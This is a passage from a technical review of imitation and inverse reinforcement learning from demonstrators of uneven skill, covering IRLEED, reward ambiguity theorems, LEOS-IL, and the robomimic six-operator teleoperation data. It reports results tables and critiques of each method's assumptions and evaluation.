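Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED on a small grid world with five artificial demonstrators, in 121 combinations of precision and bias. On average, its policy earned 30.3% more reward than one learned by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage was largest when demonstrators pursued badly wrong goals with high precision. They drew each bias at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel, and the penalty relies on this.

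For larger tasks, IRLEED adds the bias and precision terms to inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), which learns a single function that represents both the reward and the policy. IQ can train online, by acting in the environment, or offline, from recordings alone. The Lunar Lander returns below are multiples of the best demonstrator's return. ILEED, included for comparison, trains only offline.

| Three demonstrators' faults | IQ online | IRLEED online | IQ offline | ILEED offline | IRLEED offline |
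|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and wrong goals | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Noise only | 0.84 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Wrong goals only | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator whenever the demonstrators had faults, and it lost almost no performance when they had none. On Cartpole, it scored 1.56 offline against ILEED's 1.38 with both faults present, but the two methods tied when the demonstrators had only one. Each demonstrator's bias in these tests came from its own randomly initialised neural network. No simulated test gave all the demonstrators the same wrong goal, which is the case the penalty handles badly.

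The third experiment mixed recordings of skilled human players of two Atari games with those of a trained program. From the combined data, IRLEED scored 910 points on Space Invaders, against 802 for ILEED and 755 for IQ. On Qbert, IRLEED scored 9336, IQ 8182 and ILEED 5511. The human players were better than the program, averaging 1801 points on Space Invaders to its 1285. But their recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing, and no method scored above 179 on that game from the human data alone. A low precision for the human players would therefore reflect the recording method rather than their skill.

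On Hopper, the data came from three policies with returns of 3457, 2121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ on the mixture, but fell well short of what either method achieved when trained on the best policy alone. If the best demonstrator is already known, it is better to train only on that one.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

IRLEED's ambiguity arises even though the method assumes a fixed form for how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy p(R).

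Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. As a result, whatever a learner does to help such a person, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the learner's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they show that this preference picks the wrong explanations. Three nonsensical ones are about as short as any explanation can be:

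- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always does what they want least.

Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is. Anchoring, for example, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible explanations are longer, and they call this a conjecture.

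A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. If someone wants R and plans with p, an observer can equally suppose that they want −R and plan with a function that flips the sign of the reward before applying p. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. This is label inversion again, applied to goals. IRLEED rules out one form of it by forbidding negative precision, but the last row of the drivers' table shows that the biases can still produce it.

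Watching people in many situations settles some ambiguities about rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that when actions have sufficiently different effects in different environments, the inferred reward carries over to new environments, even if the data do not identify it completely. But a planner that ignores rewards can fit the behaviour in every environment, so Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains.

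They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation cannot supply. IRLEED's penalty is one because it treats the demonstrators' goals as close together, and no recording shows that they are. People routinely agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

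### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues accept the theorem and ask how little a learner has to assume. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A model that allows only random error cannot distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish late.

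They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. In the first version, a neural network learns how the person plans from the tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in the others. In the second, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts its planning and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

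The tests used mazes and 12 artificial demonstrators, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some with random noise added. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum:

| What the learner assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators are optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrators make random errors | 79.7% |
| Rewards are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
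| Demonstrators are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Only that planning is the same across tasks | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. The version in that row inferred an almost worthless goal, yet it predicted behaviour best. In new mazes, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a learner has understood what someone wants.

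A neural network plans less well than an exact algorithm, so learning the planner reduced performance. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered goals worth 98.1% of the maximum, and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, at least until better learned planners exist. But in these mazes, ignoring noise hurt the exact planner far more than ignoring most of the biases did. It scored at least 96% for most of the biased demonstrators without noise and only 8.7% for an unbiased one with noise.

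A known bias can even help a learner infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist risks falling in to reach the preferred reward. A learner that accounts for the optimism can infer the preference, while one that assumes rationality may conclude that the person does not mind falling in.

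### Bounds on skill instead of a model of error

Recent theory keeps every reward that fits the demonstrations rather than choosing among the explanations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study one optimal expert alongside weaker ones, and assume that each weaker expert loses at most a known amount of reward, ξ.

In their example, the expert takes action A₁ in some state, a weaker demonstrator takes A₂, and the two behave identically afterwards. The expert's choice shows that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂, and the limit on the weaker demonstrator's losses shows that A₁ is worth at most ξ more. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, the weaker demonstrator's behaviour rules out 81% of the reward pairs that the expert's choice allows.

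A weaker demonstrator is therefore informative when she acts differently from the expert but does nearly as well. A demonstrator adds nothing if she copies the expert exactly, or if there is no useful limit on how much worse she might do. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the set of rewards takes more data than it does with a single expert.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds the set of rewards compatible with each imperfect demonstrator, given a declared limit on how far that person falls short of optimal, and keeps the rewards that appear in every set. It needs no perfect expert, no ranking, and no model of how people make mistakes, so it handles consistent errors as easily as random ones. But someone has to declare the limits, and the method will discard the true reward if a limit is too low, such as 5% for a demonstrator who loses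 20% of the possible reward.

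## Using demonstrator identity as a weak label: LEOS-IL

Stating how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal requires already knowing a good deal about their skill. Pan and colleagues' LEOS-IL (Latent Expertise and Optimality Scoring based Imitation Learning) infers skill mainly from labels that identify who made each recording. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. If one demonstrator acts well more often than another, a pair that resembles the first demonstrator's work is more likely to be good.

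### One good behaviour and one bad one

LEOS-IL assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two behaviours, one optimal and one suboptimal. The pairs that demonstrator i records follow

ρ_i(s, a) = α_i·ρ*(s, a) + (1 − α_i)·ρ_sub(s, a)

where ρ* and ρ_sub are the occupancy measures of the two policies. The expertise level α_i is the share of the demonstrator's pairs that came from the optimal policy. 2IWIL describes the whole pool with a mixture of this kind, but here each person has a separate share, and nobody knows any of the shares.

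The suboptimal policy can be anything, so LEOS-IL can represent a driver who always brakes late, which ILEED cannot. But all demonstrators share one suboptimal policy, so if one driver brakes late and another cuts corners, the model cannot represent their faults separately. It also draws each state-action pair independently, so a demonstrator with a skill of 0.5 is modeled as a random mix of pairs, half from each policy. A real driver who kept switching between the two policies would reach positions on the road that neither policy visits.

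### From who acted to how well

Take two demonstrators who recorded equal amounts, with α₁ = 0.9 and α₂ = 0.1, and let x be the probability that a given pair came from the optimal policy. The first demonstrator made 90% of the optimal pairs and 10% of the others. The probability that this person made the pair is therefore

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.8x + 0.1

A classifier trained on the identity labels estimates this number. If it gives the first demonstrator a probability of 0.74, then x = 0.8.

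For any number of demonstrators, the conversion is

T_i(x) = μ_i[(α_i − α′)x + α′(1 − α_i)] / Σ_j μ_j[(α_j − α′)x + α′(1 − α_j)]

Here μ_i is demonstrator i's share of the data, and α′ is the share of pairs that are optimal in the setting where the scores will be used. Pan and colleagues set α′ to 0.5. The score x then exceeds 0.5 whenever a pair is more typical of the optimal policy than of the suboptimal one, no matter how rare optimal pairs are in the data.

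A neural network outputs x, a fixed last layer applies T, and the loss compares the result with the demonstrator's identity. Removing the last layer after training leaves a model that scores any pair. The technique comes from Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*, who used it on sets of images that contained two classes in different proportions. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, it finds the same classifier as training on the true labels would. They supplied the proportions, which correspond to the demonstrators' skills, whereas LEOS-IL has to estimate them.

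### Why an expert has to answer at least once

If the two skills swap, so that α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, the formula becomes 0.9 − 0.8x, and the same output of 0.74 gives x = 0.2. The classifier fits the identity labels equally well in both cases, so this is label inversion again.

If the two skills are equal, each demonstrator made half of the optimal pairs and half of the others, so the correct output is 0.5 for every pair. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*. A single unlabelled set does not allow an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error, even if its class proportions are known, but two sets with different known proportions do. Pairs from two equally skilled demonstrators have the same proportions, so they amount to a single set.

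To detect inversion, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check the predicted labels of five pairs. If most are wrong, LEOS-IL reverses every score and every skill. Pan and colleagues say one query would be enough because the first stage labels more than 99% of pairs correctly. Accuracy was that high when the demonstrators' skills varied widely, but it was 86% with six weak demonstrators on the simulated walker Walker2d. At 86%, a single query about a random pair would reverse a correct solution about one time in seven, compared with about one in fifty for five queries.

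Knowing which of two demonstrators is more skilled might work as well as judging individual actions. In *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023) estimated the proportion of positive examples in each of several unlabelled sets after learning only which of two sets contained more of them. Guessing the proportions at random worked poorly. In a robotics laboratory, the equivalent would be a supervisor's knowledge that one operator is better than another.

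Such answers don't help if the demonstrators differ in style. For the two faultless drivers who pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the classifier is always right, and LEOS-IL can account for this by giving one driver a skill of 1 and the other a skill of 0. An expert would approve of both drivers' actions, so which driver gets the 0 would depend on the choice of pairs to query.

### Anchor points

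Even when the direction is settled, the identity labels may fit many values of the skills. Imagine that the classifier's output for two demonstrators with equal amounts of data never goes above 0.74 or below 0.26. Each row of this table explains the outputs exactly:

| Skills of the two demonstrators | Score x where the output is 0.74 | Score x where the output is 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 and 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
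| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Pan and colleagues handle this by assuming that the data contain anchor points, meaning some pairs that almost certainly came from the optimal policy and some that almost certainly came from the suboptimal one. Only the first row has scores of 1 and 0, so it is the one that fits this assumption. If the third row is the true one, their method underestimates the better demonstrator's skill, giving 0.74 instead of 0.90.

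Research on mislabelled data makes the same assumption for the same reason. In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), anchor points guarantee a single "cleanest" explanation of the noisy labels. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which a 2% error in the estimated mixing rates changes which class looks most probable.

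Anchor points are plausible for the driver who brakes late, because he passes through combinations of speed and distance that a careful driver never reaches. They are less plausible if the weaker policy is the good one plus occasional slips, because the weaker policy then sometimes does everything the good one does. The recordings do not show which case applies. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, note that irreducibility, the general form of the anchor-point condition, usually cannot be tested from unlabelled mixtures alone. They propose a condition that can be checked on held-out data, namely that at least two of the measured quantities are independent within each component. This condition may be hard to satisfy for a walking robot, whose joints move together.

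### Estimating scores and skills in turn

LEOS-IL alternates between the two unknowns, much as the Dawid–Skene algorithm does:

1. Give each demonstrator a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the scoring model on the identity labels, using the current skills in T.
3. Set each demonstrator's skill to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
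5. If the variance of the estimated skills is below 0.0005, start again from new random values. Otherwise, query the expert.

Unlike the Dawid–Skene algorithm, step 3 counts each pair as wholly optimal or wholly suboptimal. A pair's score is also the same whoever recorded it, which distorts the skill estimates when the two policies overlap. Suppose 40% of a task is routine and both policies perform it identically, so those pairs score 0.5. If half of them fall on each side of the threshold, a demonstrator with a skill of 0.9 is estimated at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74, and one with a skill of 0.1 at 0.26. Counting each routine pair as half optimal would give the same estimates. They would stay at 0.9 and 0.1 only if a routine pair counted as 0.9 optimal when the better demonstrator recorded it and 0.1 optimal when the weaker one did. The theorem behind the conversion assumes that the skills are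 correct, and Pan and colleagues do not prove that the alternation finds the correct ones.

The restart rule is needed because some starting values lead the model to give everyone nearly the same skill, and T then carries no information. When skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the first attempt always passed. When they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, passing took an average of 8.8 attempts on Ant and 9.8 on HalfCheetah. The rule cannot detect inversion, because replacing every skill α with 1 − α leaves the variance the same. It would also reject a correct estimate if the demonstrators really were similar. For example, six people with skills spaced evenly from 0.08 to 0.12 have a variance of about 0.0002, which would always trigger a restart.

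### The online stage

The scoring model has seen only the demonstrations, so its scores may be wrong in the unfamiliar states that a beginner reaches. In the second stage, the learner acts in the environment, and each of 200 rounds improves both the scores and the policy:

1. The learner collects new pairs by following its current policy.
2. The scoring model trains again on the identity labels, with a penalty for giving the learner's pairs high scores. It also trains on blends of learner pairs and high-scoring demonstration pairs, which smooths the boundary between them.
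3. LEOS-IL picks out the share k of the demonstration pairs with the highest scores. These become the high-scoring pairs for the next round.
4. The learner improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − x) as the reward. A pair with a score of 0.2 earns 0.22, and one with a score of 0.8 earns 1.61.

As the learner approaches optimal play, its pairs become hard to tell from the good demonstrations, yet step 2 still treats them as bad. LEOS-IL therefore freezes the selection in step 3 once fewer than 30 pairs have changed in each of five consecutive rounds. On Ant, with demonstrators of widely varying skill, the learner reached a return of 6085 with this rule and 2130 without it. Reselecting pairs in each round mattered more when the demonstrators were weak, and the return on Ant then fell from 5932 to 3316 without it.

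In their conference abstract, Pan and colleagues announced guarantees of optimal policy recovery and convergence, but the theorem in the full paper holds only under certain conditions. It assumes exact scores, a learner that stays within the demonstrated pairs, and scores below 1, since a score of 1 gives an infinite reward. An exact anchor point for the optimal policy has a score of 1, so the assumption that anchor points exist is compatible with scores below 1 only if the anchor points' scores are close to 1 without reaching it.

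The remaining condition is meant to stop the learner from repeating a few high-scoring pairs, but it is very strict. Suppose the optimal policy splits its time equally between two pairs that earn the same reward. The condition requires that, for every policy available to the learner, the sum of (share of time)² / 0.5 over the two pairs is at most 1. A policy that splits its time 60 to 40 gives 0.72 + 0.32 = 1.04, which exceeds the limit. Most robots could behave that way, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

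### Returns and skill estimates

The tests used the same kind of artificial demonstrators as the earlier Ant experiment, on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first setting and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the second. The oracle is GAIL trained only on the truly optimal pairs, and RIL is a robust method that assumes most of the data are good. The results below are mean returns.

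| Task and range of skills | LEOS-IL | Oracle | WGAIL | RIL | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1–0.9 | 6085 | 5660 | 1744 | 102 | 1428 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1–0.9 | 8751 | 9278 | 4336 | 1632 | 1526 |
| Swimmer, 0.1–0.9 | 305 | 294 | 116 | 29 | 17 |
| Walker2d, 0.1–0.9 | 3959 | 3703 | 665 | 1187 | 440 |
| Ant, 0.05–0.15 | 5932 | 5542 | 972 | 2 | 1377 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.05–0.15 | 7335 | 9194 | 3976 | 964 | 3768 |
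| Swimmer, 0.05–0.15 | 195 | 244 | 49 | 45 | 34 |
| Walker2d, 0.05–0.15 | 2962 | 3533 | 704 | 1140 | 605 |

LEOS-IL came close to the oracle, and sometimes beat it, without knowing which pairs were good. But the oracle is not an upper limit on performance, since on HalfCheetah, even with perfect sorting, the imitator scored far below the 15,948 earned by the policy that supplied the optimal pairs.

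The skill estimates were almost exact in the first setting, with average errors below 0.004 on all five tasks (Hopper has skill estimates but no returns). In the second setting, the errors were 0.03 on Swimmer, 0.04 on HalfCheetah and between 0.10 and 0.13 on the other three. Since the average true skill was 0.10, those last errors are as large as the skills themselves:

| Demonstrator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
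|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True skill | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Estimate on Swimmer | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Estimate on Ant | 0.148 | 0.170 | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Estimate on Walker2d | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.219 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.287 |

The estimates rank the demonstrators correctly every time, but false positives make the estimates too high. On Ant, the first stage marked about 11% of the suboptimal pairs as optimal and missed almost none of the optimal ones. A demonstrator with true skill α therefore gets an estimate of roughly α + 0.11(1 − α), which is 0.15 for the weakest demonstrator and 0.24 for the strongest. The ranking can be trusted here, but the estimates overstate skill, and the weakest demonstrator's estimate on Ant is three times their true skill.

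The false positives hardly hurt the learner's performance, because the online stage corrected most of them. On Ant, only 52% of the pairs marked optimal after the first stage were actually optimal, compared with 98% after the second. Supplying the true skills from the start improved returns only slightly.

### How fair the comparison was

ILEED and behavioural cloning learn only from the recordings, whereas LEOS-IL also trained in the environment for 200 rounds of 15,000 steps, three million in all. The gap between LEOS-IL and ILEED therefore combines the effects of better skill estimates and this extra training, which the tests do not separate. The comparisons with WGAIL and RIL are more even because those methods also trained in the environment. VILD would have been the most informative comparison, since it needs the same inputs as LEOS-IL except for the expert queries, but Pan and colleagues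 discuss it without testing it.

The choice of when to stop training also hurt ILEED. The table averages the last five saved versions of each policy. On Swimmer, ILEED's best saved version earned 345 in the first setting and 255 in the second, more than LEOS-IL's averages of 305 and 195. Finding that version requires the true reward, which a user would not have, but its score shows that ILEED learned to swim and then lost the ability. On the other three tasks, even ILEED's best version was far behind.

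The data also suited LEOS-IL. Every demonstrator's pairs came from the same two policies, which is the mixture the method assumes. The two policies were also very different, earning 6766 and 1266 on Ant, so there were probably many pairs that only one of them would produce. The uniform mistakes put ILEED at a disadvantage, and the tests included no data from people.

LEOS-IL needed a carefully chosen α′, the assumed share of optimal pairs, when the demonstrators were weak. On Ant with widely varying skills, any α′ from 0.3 to 0.8 gave nearly perfect labels. With weak demonstrators, any value of 0.4 or below, including the true average of 0.1, caused every pair to be labeled suboptimal, and 0.6 gave labels that were only 20% correct.

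The other was k, the share of pairs treated as optimal in the online stage. Pan and colleagues set it to the true share, which was 0.5 in one setting and 0.1 in the other, but a user would not know it. They recommend erring on the low side, which did little harm. With weak demonstrators on Ant, raising k above the true share cut the return from 5932 at k = 0.1 to 3663 at 0.15 and 1757 at 0.2. A user could try to set k from the method's own skill estimates, but on Ant those average 0.197. That would put the return close to 1757, not far above the 1473 that plain cloning reached without any practice.

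## Six robot operators: the robomimic multi-human data

The demonstrators in the LEOS-IL tests were programs, whose differences are more orderly than those between human robot operators. Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on recordings from the six people in the robomimic benchmark, who operated robots through a crowdsourcing platform. Collecting demonstrations this way has since become an industry.

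### From phones to paid shifts

Demonstrators have to steer the robot in real time, so collecting demonstrations from a crowd requires a controller that ordinary people own. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *RoboTurk*, used the iPhone. The operator moves the phone, a simulated robot arm on a distant server copies the movement, and a web browser shows live video of the arm. Eight students sorting objects into bins took an average of 90 seconds with the phone, 79 with a virtual reality (VR) controller and 151 with a keyboard. Remote contractors then made 3,224 attempts at two tasks, and the researchers kept the 2,218 that succeeded.

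Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, moved the platform to three physical robot arms. In one week, 54 remote users recorded 111 hours of finding objects in a cluttered bin, stacking cups and flattening laundry. Some users were much faster than others, and users sped up with practice. Their methods also differed. For example, one person flattened a towel by lifting a side and pushing the remaining flap open, while another dragged it by a corner. Cloning from all the laundry recordings failed, which the researchers attributed to the diversity of the demonstrations. They had some success when they used only the segments in which the arm goes to a corner and lifts it.

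Collecting robot data is now a paid job. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) puts its cost at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. The Los Angeles Times, in *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), describes a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Some collectors in China earn 120 yuan a day, according to 钛媒体's news report *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026). The report describes some workers who control a real robot through a VR headset, and others who work without a robot, either doing the task by hand with a gripper that records its own path or wearing a camera that films what they see. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that the startup Memories.ai has opened a platform for gig workers who make such videos. *RoboCade* (2025) turns remote control of robots into a game so that people might do it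 without pay.

### How collectors screen operators

RoboTurk first filtered attempts by whether they succeeded, which reveals little about how well they went. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer, 2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collection, recommends also judging recordings on directness, smoothness and duration. In its tests, policies trained on recordings with needless detours reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. When 80% of the recordings had detours, the policy worked 29% more slowly.

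Some collectors screen or train people first. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, let novices record only after at least ten minutes of practice and 20 successes. They sent home one of the 19 novices, who had not managed this in 45 minutes. Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave six of twelve people a short training course. Those six later restarted tasks less often and finished them faster.

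*RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) describes rotating shifts to limit fatigue, and staff who check the videos afterwards against twelve criteria, such as unintended contact. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) proposes giving the operator written feedback after each recording. With wearable cameras, the problem is often framing. 高 (2026), in *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场*, reports that 93% to 95% of the footage from head-worn phones and action cameras is usable, and that workers need training to move their heads so that their hands stay in view.

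Agarwal and colleagues collected over 7,500 recordings in five days from more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries. They kept the half of the recordings in which the arm travelled the shortest distance. Diffusion policies trained on these recordings succeeded 94% of the time at one clean-up task and 12% of the time at a kitchen task. Agarwal and colleagues credit the filter for the good results, but they trained only on filtered data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter helped.

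### Six people, six learning methods

Mandlekar and colleagues recruited two experienced operators (the "better" pair), two adequate ones (the "okay" pair) and two inexperienced ones (the "worse" pair). Each person recorded 50 demonstrations per task. A single experienced operator also recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. Square, the nut-and-rod task from the ILEED test, takes more precision.

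They trained six methods on the data. Plain behavioural cloning chooses an action from the current state alone. BC-RNN, the recurrent version from the ILEED test, also has a memory. HBC (hierarchical behavioural cloning) first predicts a state the task should reach a little later, then chooses actions to reach it. IRIS also estimates the value of each of these intermediate goals. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from the recordings, without practising, which actions lead to a reward. Here the reward is a point for finishing the task.

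The table gives success rates on Square in percent. CQL is missing because it never got above 5.3%.

| Recordings | Number | Plain cloning | BC-RNN | HBC | IRIS | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 44.7 | 38.7 | 5.3 |
| Okay pair | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 52.0 | 42.0 | 6.7 |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 32.0 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 50.7 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
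| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 15.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 22.0 |
| All six people | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 14.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 50.0 |

The worse pair's recordings hurt plain cloning but help BC-RNN. Adding them to the better pair's recordings lowers plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% and raises BC-RNN from 66.0% to 73.3%. Removing them from the full six-person dataset raises plain cloning by four points and lowers BC-RNN by four.

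Poor demonstrations can teach a robot bad habits, but they also cover more situations and include more examples of recovering from trouble. Square is hard enough for the extra examples to matter. When Mandlekar and colleagues cut the data to a half or a fifth, BC-RNN's success on Square fell substantially. A method that copes with the bad habits can therefore benefit from the extra coverage.

Memory is one plausible reason why BC-RNN copes with mixed-quality data. When the arm is hovering above the nut, a skilled operator would close the gripper, while an unskilled one who has just missed would back away. A policy that sees only the current state has to fit both responses to that state, but one that remembers the last few movements can tell the cases apart. Mandlekar and colleagues note that people may not act on the current observation alone. Predicting a range of possible actions also matters.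 When they made BC-RNN predict a single action instead, its results on the six operators' data dropped, with a 58% relative drop on a two-arm task.

The success rates are inflated by the way policies were selected. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy every 50 rounds of training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result of each run, averaged over three runs. Someone with a physical robot could rarely run that many tests. When they chose the final policy, or the one with the lowest error on held-out data, success was 10% to 100% lower in relative terms. Noise alone could account for part of the seven points that BC-RNN gained from adding the worse pair's demonstrations. But the gain also appears when those demonstrations are added to the okay pair's, and it appears on both tasks.

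Keeping the unskilled operators' recordings helped BC-RNN, but 200 recordings by one experienced operator gave a higher success rate (84.0%, bottom row of the table) than 300 by six people. The real gap may be wider, because Mandlekar and colleagues gave the single-operator policies 400 steps per attempt and the others 500. A laboratory that can still choose whom to hire should prefer the expert. This comparison doesn't show whether the advantage comes from skill or from having only one style in the data.

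### Can, where there is less to gain

On the easier task, BC-RNN reached 92.0% from the worse pair alone, 99.3% from the better pair and 100% from all six people, so sorting the operators could hardly improve it. Plain cloning was more sensitive to the operators' skill. It scored 83.3% on the better pair's recordings. Adding the okay pair's recordings raised that to 90.7%, while adding the worse pair's instead lowered it to 76.0%. Plain cloning scored 86.0% on all six people's recordings and 95.3% on the single experienced operator's.

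### Slow operators supply most of the data

The researchers use the length of a recording as a stand-in for its quality, since less skilled people take longer. These are average lengths in time steps:

| Operators | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 116 | 151 |
| Better pair | 143 | 185 |
| Okay pair | 181 | 265 |
| Worse pair | 304 | 357 |

The groups fall in the expected order, but longer recordings also carry more weight in training, because cloning learns from state-action pairs and a slow recording contains more of them. In the mixture of worse and better operators on Square, each pair of operators supplied 100 recordings, but the worse pair supplied 357 / (357 + 185) = 66% of the steps. Plain cloning therefore gave the worse pair about twice the weight of the better pair. Weighting each recording equally would remove that imbalance without anyone having to judge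 skill.

Slowness also affects the score directly. The lengths of the worse pair's recordings on Square have a standard deviation of 150 steps. If those lengths followed a bell curve, about one in six recordings would run past the 500 steps that a policy gets. A faithful copy of these operators would therefore run out of time on attempts that the operators completed. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that a longer time limit closes most of the gap between the "better" and "worse" recordings.

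Demonstration length can also reflect things other than skill. The six operators were tens to several thousand miles from the server. In the 2018 RoboTurk tests, connecting from California to a server in China added 24 to 28 seconds to a task, and *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the time people needed to reach a 2-centimetre target. If the slow operators were also the distant ones, some of the difference in length is due to their connections.

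Some extra movement is useful, too. In a Maniformer experiment, operators used the nearer arm to pick up a block outside the robot's view. When operators knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained policy chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than chance. When they first leaned the robot over to look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. A filter that discards roundabout recordings could therefore remove demonstrations that teach a robot to look before reaching.

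### Rewards did not help to tell good from bad

Offline reinforcement learning worked well on data from partly trained programs but poorly on the six people's Square recordings, although it should suit mixed-quality data because it can learn which actions lead to success and ignore the rest. With the program data, BCQ lifted a cube 91.3% of the time, against 65.3% for plain cloning. With the Square recordings, its success rate was 14.0%.

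Mandlekar and colleagues then built a simpler test. One operator made two recordings from each of 100 starting positions on the Can task, placing the can correctly in one and tossing it out of the bin in the other. The two recordings in each pair start similarly, so a method only has to learn which ending earns the reward. IRIS succeeded 75.3% of the time and BC-RNN, which ignores the reward, 70.0%. BCQ reached 44.7% and CQL 6.0%. When trained on only 100 good recordings, BC-RNN succeeds nearly every time.

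This is a reason for caution about VILD, ILEED and LEOS-IL, because most of the evidence for them comes from artificial demonstrators, and BCQ also looked strong on artificial data. ILEED is the only one of the three with results on data from these operators. It improved by a few points on the smaller subsets and did not improve on the data from all six people.

### Who counted as skilled

The researchers assigned the skill groups themselves, based on the operators' experience. The recording lengths support the order of the groups, but each group has only two people, so a difference between groups may come from individual habits. The data cannot show whether a third inexperienced operator's demonstrations would have harmed plain cloning as much.

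Operators also become more skilled as they work. The Maniformer team followed six operators over five to seven weeks, and their output rose from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. A method that gives each person one fixed skill level would average their early work with their later, more skilled work. Fifty recordings per task leave less room for such improvement, but a company that keeps its operators for months should expect it.

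### Newer policies on the same recordings

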